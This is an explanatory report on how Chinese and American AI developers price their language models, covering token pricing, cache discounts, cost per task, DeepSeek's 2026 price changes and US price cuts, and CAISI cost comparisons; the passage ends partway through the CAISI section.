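# Chinese and American AI developers: costs, user experience, deployment and competition on price

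## What is being compared, and what competing on price means

Large language models are programs that write text and computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by themselves. Nearly all of the strongest come from companies in the United States and China, which charge customers according to how much they use. Chinese companies have had a reputation for charging far less than American ones since January 2025. That month DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, offered a reasoning model called R1 at about one twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's o1-preview, according to the price lists in Taboga (2026), *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

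Chinese developers' reputation for low prices no longer fits every case. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at the same price OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

A company competes on price when it tries to win buyers by charging less for something they regard as comparable. A low list price alone does not show this, because the model may be weaker, or it may need so many more words to finish a job that the buyer saves nothing.

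### The companies

The main American competitors at the frontier (the strongest models available at a given time) are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies make competitive models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). The best known include four specialist laboratories and three conglomerates.

| Company | Main models | Background |
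|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V and R series | Laboratory that grew out of a side project at a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Laboratory, privately owned |
| Zhipu AI, or Z.ai | GLM | Laboratory from Tsinghua University, listed on the stock market |
| MiniMax | M series | Laboratory, listed on the stock market |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Online retail and cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Doubao, Seedance | Owner of TikTok |
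| Tencent | Hy (Hunyuan) | Messaging, games and cloud computing |
| OpenAI | GPT | Laboratory; Microsoft and Amazon are investors |
| Anthropic | Claude | Laboratory; Amazon and Alphabet are investors |
| Google | Gemini | Search, advertising and cloud computing; part of Alphabet |

The split between laboratories and conglomerates affects how each can sustain low prices. A laboratory has little to sell except its models, so it can charge low prices only if it keeps its costs down or its backers cover the losses. A conglomerate can use a model to bring in other business. Taboga notes that Alibaba and Tencent can earn money from a model through their distribution, infrastructure and customer relationships. Google plainly has the same option. DeepSeek doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it works like a laboratory but is backed by a hedge fund.

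### The frontier in December 2026

American models lead Chinese ones by more than they seemed to in early autumn. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines nine evaluations into one score, the Intelligence Index. In early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon stood at 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

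Part of that gap appeared when the test changed. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, three points behind the leader. Days later Artificial Analysis revised the index, 60% of which now uses private questions or withheld answers, and the same model was then 12 points behind. Shortly before the revision, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was only about 3%. The 12-point figure deserves more weight because developers have less chance to prepare a model for questions they cannot see.

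Estimates of the lag in months also vary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an earlier American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

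### How developers charge for a model

Developers bill by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word or part of one. A customer's software sends requests through an API (an interface between programs), and the developer publishes a price per million tokens, called the posted price.

Developers usually set separate per-token prices for input, output and cached input. Input is the text the customer sends. Output is the text the model writes, normally including its reasoning before it answers. Output costs more because the model produces tokens one after another, whereas it can read input in bulk. Cached input is text the model has recently processed and can reuse. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the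 Intelligence Index* (2026).

The cached price can determine the bill for an agent, a program that works through a task in many steps. At each step the agent sends the history of its work back to the model, so the input piles up. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, running the model through the Intelligence Index took 28.3 billion input tokens and only 275 million output tokens. That input would cost about $226,000 at Anthropic's full input price of $8 per million tokens, but about $4,500 at the cached price, which is 98% lower.

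Cache discounts also differ between developers. Moonshot's input price for Kimi K3.1 Pro was $2 per million tokens in October 2026, a quarter of Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2 a month later. But Moonshot's discount for cached input is 90%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, which makes Kimi's cached input more expensive than Fable's, at about $0.20 against about $0.16.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work, so cost per task is a better guide than any posted price. Among ten leading models that Artificial Analysis compared in October 2026, cost per task ranged from $0.96 to $13.04. A single model can cover most of that range, because customers choose its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its low setting, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at its highest, for $10.04.

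None of these figures covers subscriptions or private contracts. Taboga argues that the commercial terms for coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code depend more on subscription packages than on token sales.

The price of using a model reflects the costs of training and inference. Training builds the model once, and its cost doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Inference means running the model for a customer, which takes chips and electricity every time. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, most of which is inference. It leaves out training and research, so a developer can report a healthy gross margin and still lose a lot of money.

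Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download for free and run, though the training data and source code may stay private. Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on a local server and found it as good as Claude for around 70% of his daily work. Users like Li, who run the model themselves, do not pay Zhipu's price per token. Open weights also hold down the developer's own prices, because any company with suitable chips can host the model and sell access to it. Taboga observes that the cost of renting chips therefore limited what anyone could charge for R1.

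### A worked example

Take two invented models, A and B, which do the same job. To keep the arithmetic short, each has one price for all tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price per million tokens | $10 | $4 |
| Tokens used per task | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Cost per task to the user | $0.20 | $0.16 |
| Cost to serve a million tokens | $4 | $3 |
| Cost to serve a task | $0.08 | $0.12 |
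| Gross margin | 60% | 25% |

The cost per task is the posted price multiplied by the tokens used. The gross margin is the price minus the cost to serve, divided by the price. For A, this is (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%.

B's posted price per token is 60% lower than A's, but its user saves only 20% on each task because B uses twice as many tokens. B's developer spends less per token than A's but more per task, and it keeps 4 cents per task while A's keeps 12. If each developer had spent $30 million on training, A's would need 250 million tasks to earn that back and B's 750 million.

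If A always succeeds but B fails one time in four, the user has to rerun some tasks. This raises B's cost per finished task to about 21 cents, which eliminates the saving.

### Four explanations of a low price

One possible reason for B's low posted price is that B costs less to serve. If serving it cost $1.60 per million tokens, its $4 price would leave the same 60% margin as A's $10. Better engineering can lower costs in this way. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, credited DeepSeek V4 with a design that handles very long texts at a fraction of its predecessor's computing cost (*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026).

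Developers can also cut costs through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This saves on research and training but does not directly lower the cost of inference. McGuire put DeepSeek's saving at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but showed no calculation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts see other reasons for the companies' progress.

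Technical reports can support a claim of lower cost if they give enough detail for outsiders to check. Open weights allow a further check. If several unrelated hosts keep selling the same model at about the developer's price, that price probably covers the cost of inference. It may not cover the cost of training, which the hosts did not pay for.

A developer may instead accept a thinner margin, as B's developer does in the table. Fierce competition may force it to, or it may choose a low price now to win customers who will be worth more later, a strategy called penetration pricing. Company accounts can provide evidence of this, especially if gross margin falls when prices fall. Zhipu and MiniMax report their results to shareholders, but a conglomerate's accounts are less informative because it may report its model business only as part of a much larger division.

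Of the possible explanations for a lower price, lower quality is the hardest to see in a price list. By Liu's figures, in August 2026 Zhipu charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic charged $10 for Claude Sonnet 5. Zhipu's price was a discount only if the two models do the same work equally well. Speed also affects price. Moonshot charges twice as much for a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times faster.

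The evidence needed is a controlled test that counts failures and compares each Chinese model with an equally capable American one, which may well be cheap. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models on its cost frontier, the set of models that no rival beats on both score and cost per task. So on those tasks, for every Chinese model compared, some American model scored at least as well for no more money.

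The remaining explanation is money from a parent company, investors or the state. If B cost $5 per million tokens to serve, its developer would lose 4 cents on every task, and somebody would have to cover the loss. McGuire called Chinese government subsidies a likely reason for DeepSeek's low prices, but again gave no figure. OpenAI and Anthropic also draw on wealthy investors, so any difference between the two countries lies in how much outside money developers receive and whether it pays for cheap tokens or for research.

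Subsidies are also easy to mistake for efficiency. If a local government pays half of a data centre's electricity bill, the developer's accounts will show a lower cost of serving users. Telling the two apart requires public records of grants, power prices and computing vouchers, as well as the terms on which a parent company supplies chips.

These explanations can overlap. An efficient developer may also accept a thin margin and take a grant, so the realistic aim is to find out how much each contributes.

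### Three tests for a systematic pattern

A claim that Chinese developers as a group compete on price needs more evidence than a handful of cheap models. First, most of the seven Chinese companies should charge less than American rivals for models of similar ability, and they should do so for flagships as well as for small, fast models.

Whether a Chinese model looks cheap can depend on which American model it is compared with. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $2 for input and $10 for output, cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. By Taboga's figures, its predecessor Kimi K3, at $3 and $15, was cheaper in July than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more expensive than Grok 4.5 from the American company xAI, which cost $2 and $6. A fair comparison has to set a level of ability first, then compare the prices of models at that level.

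Persistence means that the discount survives pressure. One such pressure is a shortage of chips, because a seller that can't serve all its customers has good reason to charge more. In April 2026 DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers, and McGuire argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' collection that this made the model's price irrelevant for the time being. By then DeepSeek, known in 2025 for its low prices, was already charging more for V4 Pro than Moonshot and Zhipu charged for comparable models. Moonshot also ran short in July, when it stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3.

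Investors are another source of pressure. Zhipu and MiniMax answer to public shareholders, and Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing in the summer of 2026. A discount that ends when shareholders ask for profits is more like an introductory offer. American companies can also eliminate a Chinese discount by cutting their own prices. Liu reported in August that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

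The third test, cause, is to identify which of the four explanations accounts for the discount. It is the hardest to apply because the best evidence is in private accounts, but the forecast depends on it. A discount that comes from lower costs can last until American engineers match them. One that comes from thin margins can last as long as investors accept them, and one that comes from subsidies can last as long as the payer has a reason to continue. If the cause is lower quality, Chinese developers are not undercutting anyone, because their lower prices reflect a worse product.

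## Price lists from 2024 to 2026

Published price lists show that Chinese companies charge less than American ones, but the size of the discount depends heavily on the company and the month. DeepSeek changed its API prices three times between late April and mid-September 2026, including one sharp increase. By the end of September, OpenAI was selling a small model for less per token than DeepSeek's cheapest model.

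### The price war of May 2024

In May 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo cost $10. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices within weeks. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), an economic study of model prices since 2020, dates a lasting change in the whole market to May 2024.

Du collected 62 prices from notable model releases and used a Chow test to find when the price trend changed. The test measures how much better two trend lines, one for prices before a chosen date and one for prices after it, fit the data than a single line does. Du ran it for each candidate date, and the improvement was greatest at 1 May 2024, with an F-statistic of 5.74 and a reported p-value of 0.005. Du concludes that technology drove prices down before that date and that competition drove them down faster afterwards.

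The result is weaker than it appears from the p-value. Trying many dates and keeping the best one tends to produce a large F-statistic by chance, so the ordinary p-value doesn't apply. In the standard tables for this kind of search, the 5% threshold is about 5.9, slightly above Du's F-statistic.

The change is also hard to credit to China. Only nine of the 62 prices belong to Chinese models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same month at $5, half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, but this was only about a week after DeepSeek-V2 appeared, too soon for the price to be a response. Du also found no significant difference between the rates at which American and Chinese prices fell, although a comparison with so few Chinese prices could easily miss one.

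Du's other main finding is that prices fell much faster for cheap models than for expensive ones. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest group and every 1.55 years in the middle group, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. This contrast is partly due to Du counting a model as a flagship only if its input price was above $5, so a strong model launched at a low price fell into another group. DeepSeek's R1 would not have qualified as a flagship. These groups therefore can't show whether Chinese developers sell flagships at low prices.

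### R1 and the price of reasoning

In January 2025, R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's o1 cost $15 and $60. Until then, models that reason at length before answering had cost many times more than ordinary ones. Du argues that R1's price showed this premium came from market power, because no firm could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive.

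That argument depends on DeepSeek having made a profit at $0.55. A price list cannot confirm this, because DeepSeek could have charged the same price if R1 was subsidised or sold at a loss.

R1 did not end the premium on reasoning models either. In Du's quarterly figures, reasoning models cost 19 times as much as other models at the end of 2024, about half as much as other models in the quarter of R1's release, and 23 times as much in the next quarter. These swings probably reflect a handful of releases, since the prices for reasoning models match those of o1, R1 and OpenAI's later o3. Still, the figures show that OpenAI could launch a reasoning model at $10 for input a few months after R1.

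### DeepSeek V4: down in spring, up in August

DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Flash and Pro. Willison listed Flash at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, and Pro at $1.74 and $3.48, and called Pro the cheapest of the larger frontier models. V4 Pro was 13% cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ($2 and $12) for input and 71% cheaper for output, so how much a customer saved depended on their mix of input and output tokens.

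Days later DeepSeek took 75% off V4 Pro until 5 May and cut the price of cached input by 90% for all its models, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026). On 22 May it announced that it would make the discount permanent, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026). The new standard price for output was $0.87.

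Lower costs probably do not explain this cut. According to Digital Pakistan's *DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped 75% price cut permanently*, DeepSeek at launch blamed V4 Pro's price on a shortage of high-end computing and predicted that it would fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume in the second half of the year. The cut came before then, and DeepSeek did not confirm that new chips had made it possible. DeepSeek may have cut the price to increase use before its approaching funding round, because investors like to see rapid growth in use.

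DeepSeek soon had more demand than it could comfortably serve. At the end of June, it told customers that it would double its prices during Chinese working hours, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). The surcharge had no start date, and *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026), a dated history of the changes, still listed it as pending in August. DeepSeek then announced a much larger increase.

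From 17 August, Beijing time, DeepSeek charged $3.96 for V4 Pro output at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, according to its *Models & Pricing*. The peak price was 14% above the launch price, but new input, at $1.32, was still 24% below its launch price. Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that V4 Flash's output price rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak.

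Many customers outside China never paid the peak price. It applied only on weekdays, for three hours from 9 a.m. and four hours from 2 p.m. in Beijing, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. In New York in summer, those hours fell between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., so an American office could work all day at the off-peak price. An office in Paris, however, would have paid the peak price all morning.

### What the changes did to a coding agent's bill

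A coding agent working through a long task on V4 Pro might send 10 million tokens of cached input and 1 million of new input, and write 0.2 million tokens of output. In July the bill would have been 10 × 0.025 + 1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.45 yuan. The table gives DeepSeek's prices in yuan per million tokens and the bill for the same token counts at each price. The August prices come from Eastmoney's *DeepSeek API今起正式调价 最高涨幅达1100%* (2026) and the September prices from TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026).

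| Model and date | Cached input | New input | Output | Bill (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, late April, before the discount | 0.1 | 12 | 24 | 17.80 |
| V4 Pro, with the 75% discount, to 16 August | 0.025 | 3 | 6 | 4.45 |
| V4 Pro, from 17 August, peak | 0.3 | 9 | 27 | 17.40 |
| V4 Pro, from 17 August, off-peak | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 8.70 |
| V4.1 Flash, from 10 September, peak | 0.04 | 2 | 8 | 4.00 |
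| V4.1 Flash, from 10 September, off-peak | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |

The August increase almost quadrupled the bill at peak hours and almost doubled it at other times. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) put the increase at up to 1,100%, which is correct for cached input but misleading about the total bill. Cached input had been so cheap that a twelvefold price rise added only 2.75 yuan to this bill, while higher prices for new input added 6 yuan and higher prices for output added 4.20 yuan.

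The August peak bill is slightly lower than the bill at the undiscounted April price, so there is no increase when measured from April instead of July. The same work would have cost 26.80 yuan at the original launch price, when cached input still cost about 1 yuan. In effect, DeepSeek withdrew most of a discount that had lasted less than four months.

The August prices did not last long either. On 10 September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which it described as better than V4 Pro and cheaper to run. DeepSeek (2026) promised to pass the savings on to customers and, from 14 September, to send V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash and charge the new model's rates. That would cut the agent's bill to 4 yuan at peak and 2 yuan off-peak, less than V4 Pro had cost even with the 75% discount. But in October Yotta Labs (2026), which sells access to models, still listed V4 Pro at its August price and had not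 marked it as retired.

Whether prices fell in September depends on what a customer was using before. V4 Flash had cost 0.02, 1 and 2 yuan until August, so the same tokens would have cost 1.60 yuan. A V4 Flash customer who moved to V4.1 Flash therefore paid 25% more off-peak than in July, and two and a half times as much at peak.

Scarcity explains the August increase better than rising costs do. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more sensibly, and doubling the price when the servers are busiest fits that purpose. Doubleword, which hosts V4 Flash's open weights, offered the version released on 31 July at $0.09 for input and $0.18 for output, while DeepSeek's off-peak prices after the August increase were $0.22 and $0.66. If Doubleword covers its costs, DeepSeek was charging well above the cost of serving the model, which also points to scarcity. But one host's prices are weak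 evidence, especially since Doubleword mainly sells delayed batch processing and has limited capacity for immediate requests.

### Other Chinese developers

Zhipu raised its prices three times in 2026 by early June, by at least 30% for each model, while DeepSeek was cutting its own, according to TMTPost's *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek*. Eastmoney reported that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, put the first-quarter increase at 83% and told investors that use had grown by 400% and demand still exceeded supply.

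The large cloud companies raised some prices too. In March Alibaba's cloud business announced increases of 5% to 34% for computing and storage, with the largest for renting its own Zhenwu 810E chip. Tencent's cloud business raised the price of the company subscription for its coding and office assistants by 100% for the basic version and 154% for the top one. Baidu's cloud business raised prices before DeepSeek's August increase. Some of these are not prices per token, but they still affect model prices because a developer that rents chips from a cloud company has to recover the higher rent from its customers.

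Yet in June many of the same companies were also cutting prices. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, described a price war that followed DeepSeek's May cut:

- Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, made its MiMo V2.5 model 99% cheaper.
- Tencent cut the price of its Hy-MT2-Pro model by nearly 70%.
- MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models.
- Alibaba took 50% off Qwen3.7-Max, its newest system, for a midyear shopping festival.
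- ByteDance introduced a smaller version of its Seedance 2.0 video model at half the price of the standard one.

These price cuts differed in kind. Alibaba's was a seasonal promotion, and ByteDance's lower price was for a smaller model. Tencent cut the price of an existing product, but at about the same time it was charging companies more for its assistants. It seems to have kept prices low to get developers to try its models while charging more to companies that already relied on its software.

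In July, Moonshot charged $3 for Kimi K3's input and $15 for its output, the same prices Anthropic had charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $1.40 and $4.40 in Taboga's price table for July. DeepSeek was still charging $0.87 for V4 Pro's output, about a seventeenth of Kimi K3's price. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive American model in the table, cost about three times as much as Kimi K3. Prices that summer varied more among Chinese developers than between Moonshot and Anthropic.

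The price changes of 2026 suggest that Chinese developers cut prices to win users and raised them when they ran short of computing, though only some did both. Hualong Securities, a Chinese broker that Eastmoney quoted in August, took DeepSeek's price increase as the end of a year of destructive price-cutting in China, but the release of V4.1 Flash three weeks later makes that look premature.

### American price cuts

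American developers also cut several prices in the summer. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest model, from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output, according to 华侨网's *中国AI把价格打下来，美国巨头一口气降80%* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a *Financial Times* report of 14 August. OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, by 20%, as Liu reported. Anthropic cancelled a planned September price increase for Claude Sonnet 5.

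According to the same summary, Silicon Data, a company that tracks what customers pay per token, found that average prices for the main American developers' models had fallen by nearly a quarter since mid-July. Some of the fall may reflect customers moving to cheaper models rather than developers cutting their prices, because either would lower the average.

Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5, the same as for Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in July. Customers got a better model for the same money, which is how model prices often fall. The summary treats Opus 5 as another sign of pressure because its price was half that of Fable 5, but Anthropic had not cut the price of a token from one Opus model to the next.

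An industry insider cited in the summary said American developers were cutting prices for mid-range models and holding firm on prices for their top models. This was accurate in August and remained so for OpenAI in September. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, cost $10 for input and $50 for output, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, had cost $5 and $30 in July. Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported, although it reduced costs for some users in other ways.

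OpenAI kept cutting prices below the top tier. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Sol's output price had fallen by two thirds since July, and Luna's by 92% since before the August cut. In October OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Terra 50% below GPT-5.6 Terra, according to iFeng's commentary *亏了800亿的Anthropic冲刺IPO，其最大对手却想学DeepSeek了* (2026), which argued that OpenAI was now imitating DeepSeek.

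The top prices finally fell in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Liu and the *Financial Times* both credit Chinese competition for the summer's cuts. Their case is strongest for small models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna 12 days after DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and priced it slightly below V4.1 Flash's off-peak rate. Rivalry between American developers is the more natural explanation for the flagship cuts. GPT-6 Astra cost the same as Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2. No Chinese developer charged anything close to those prices.

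In the middle of the market, a Chinese company may have followed an American one on price. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. A few weeks later, in October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same price, a third less than Kimi K3 had cost.

### Prices in late 2026

The table gives recent posted prices in dollars per million tokens, with the month each price dates from.

| Model | Place in the developer's range | New input | Output | Date |
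|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Flagship | $8.00 | $40.00 | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Flagship | $8.00 | $40.00 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Below Fable | $4.00 | $20.00 | October |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Below Astra | $2.00 | $10.00 | October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Flagship | $2.00 | $10.00 | October |
| GLM-5.2 | Flagship in the summer | $1.40 | $4.40 | August |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | Smallest of a new family | $0.30 | $1.20 | October |
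| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Smallest of a new family | $0.15 | $0.60 | October |
| GPT-6 Luna | Smallest | $0.10 | $0.50 | September |

Kimi K3.1 Pro again looks cheap compared with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but not compared with GPT-6.1 Sol. The lowest price in the table is for an American developer's model.

Some of these comparisons change for cached input. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens of cached input for Fable 5.2, the same as the price for Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek charges $0.003 off-peak.

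The coding agent's 11.2 million tokens would cost $20 on GPT-6.2 Astra, $18 on Fable 5.2 and $6 on Kimi K3.1 Pro. On DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash they would cost $0.60 at peak and $0.30 off-peak. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached input on several of its other models. If it did the same for GPT-6 Luna, the tokens would also cost $0.30 on that model, because DeepSeek's lower price for cached input would offset Luna's lower prices for everything else.

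Price lists alone don't establish whether most Chinese companies charge less than American ones for models of similar ability, but they show that the answer isn't a simple yes. DeepSeek and Zhipu have usually been cheap compared with the American flagship models of the time. Moonshot has charged mid-range American prices since July. A customer who only wants the cheapest tokens from a major developer no longer has to buy from a Chinese company.

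### What posted prices leave out

The headline price is one of several that a developer charges for the same model. Customers who can wait for an answer pay half price for GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's Batch or Flex service, according to CloudZero's *GPT-6 pricing* (2026). Customers can also pay twice the normal price for a version of Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times faster. Anthropic adds 10% for customers who need their work to stay on computers in the United States.

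Amazon's cloud business, AWS, resells GPT-6 Astra and charges more for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, these prompts cost twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output as shorter ones. Storing text in the cache for later use costs 25% more than ordinary input, and keeping the work in one region adds another 10%.

Together, these charges can exceed the price differences between developers. The coding agent's tokens would cost $30 on GPT-6 Astra at the headline price, $15 through the Batch service, and $66 through Amazon with long prompts, regional processing and all new input stored in the cache.

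Some charges are not based on tokens. OpenAI charges a fee per call for certain tools, such as search. DeepSeek stopped charging for web searches and page retrieval on 18 November and now bills only for the tokens involved, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek API 定价调整* (2026). This lowers the cost of running an agent that searches constantly, even though no token price changed.

Promotions also make prices harder to compare. DeepSeek's 75% discount began as an offer lasting little more than a week and became the standard price. CloudZero describes GPT-5.6 Sol's later input price of $4 as promotional. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much as Sol at that price, but only twice as much as Sol at its July price.

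Posted prices also leave out how many tokens a job takes. When OpenAI doubled its flagship's input price, it promised in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model would need fewer tokens and fewer retries, and would therefore cost less per task.

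## Controlled tests of what the same task costs

The way to check a promise like OpenAI's is to give several models the same work and add up the bills. The cost of a task is a sum over the three kinds of token:

cost per task = (cached input × its price) + (new input × its price) + (output × its price)

High token counts can offset much of the saving from a low price per token, as they did for Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Taboga, K3 wrote about 130 million output tokens when Artificial Analysis ran it through the Intelligence Index in July 2026, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. At $15 per million tokens, that output cost about $1,950, or 80% of the $2,437 total. If K3 had written the median amount, the total would have been about $1,430.

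### The bill for a whole test suite

The table gives Taboga's figures for running all the tests in the index on six models.

| Model | Developer's country | Output price per million tokens, July 2026 | Cost of the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $15.00 | $2,437 |
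| GLM-5.2 | China | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | $6.00 | $640 |

Moonshot charged 50% less than OpenAI for output tokens and 40% less for input tokens, but the tests cost only 29% less to run on K3 than on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two developers discounted cached input at similar rates, K3 used roughly 20% to 40% more tokens for the same tests.

At the bottom of the table, the Chinese model's higher token use outweighed its lower price per token. xAI charged about 40% more per token for Grok 4.5 than Zhipu charged for GLM-5.2, but Grok's bill was 10% lower because GLM-5.2 used about one and a half times as many tokens. Taboga rates both models slightly below K3 in ability, and K3 cost almost four times as much as Grok.

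The order can also change with the type of work. AA-Briefcase, one of the tests in the index, sets models office tasks that end in a spreadsheet, a presentation or a mock-up. K3 cost more to run on these tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), although it cost 35% less on the full suite. Moonshot's tokens were 40% cheaper than Anthropic's, so K3 must have used at least two thirds more of them, again assuming similar cache discounts. K3 was still good value for office work because it performed better. Its Elo rating (a score from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess) was 1543 against 1347 for Opus 4.8, a gap at which the higher-rated side normally wins about three times in four.

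Estimates of how much cheaper K3 is than GPT-5.6 Sol differ widely, even on the same index. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that K3 cost $0.95 per task at its launch, compared with $1.04 for Sol, $2.75 for Fable 5 and $0.47 for GLM-5.2. That made K3 only 9% cheaper than Sol. A few weeks later, OODAloop's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* gave Artificial Analysis' estimates as $0.86 for K3 and $1.86 for Sol, which makes K3 54% cheaper.

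Part of the difference between these figures and the suite totals comes from weighting, because Artificial Analysis calculates its cost per task as a weighted average. In the version of the index it introduced in October, 4,000 of about 6,250 attempts (64%) are single questions that the model answers without tools, but these make up only 25% of the score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A model that is cheap on short questions and expensive on long jobs therefore looks better in the total than in the average. Weighting doesn't explain why the two per-task figures for Sol differ so much, though a change in the tests between the two dates could. A claim that K3 was "about 30% cheaper" than Sol needs a margin of error of at least 20 points either way.

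### DeepSeek's cost per task

DeepSeek's V4 Flash is the clearest evidence that a Chinese model can complete a task very cheaply. In the same set of estimates, it cost 3 cents per test, about a sixtieth of Sol's cost and a hundredth of Fable 5's. No plausible difference in token use could close a gap that large. V4 Flash also performed close to Claude Opus 4.8 on complex coding tests, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

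Two weeks later, DeepSeek raised V4 Flash's output price at peak hours almost fivefold. If the cost per test had risen by as much, it would have reached about 15 cents, still only a sixth of K3's.

However, comparing a small model with the American flagships makes the discount look as large as possible. A fairer comparison is with the cost of an American model of the same ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has tried to make that comparison for DeepSeek twice, with opposite results.

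### CAISI's two cost studies

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). The tests used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Across those 13, one of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, while performing about as well.

The comparison used only one of the four American models, so it shows that a buyer could do better than DeepSeek, but not that American models were generally cheaper. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, drew a broader conclusion, saying the report made it clear that American AI dominates.

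In the second study, from May 2026, CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks and found V4 Pro cheaper on five. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

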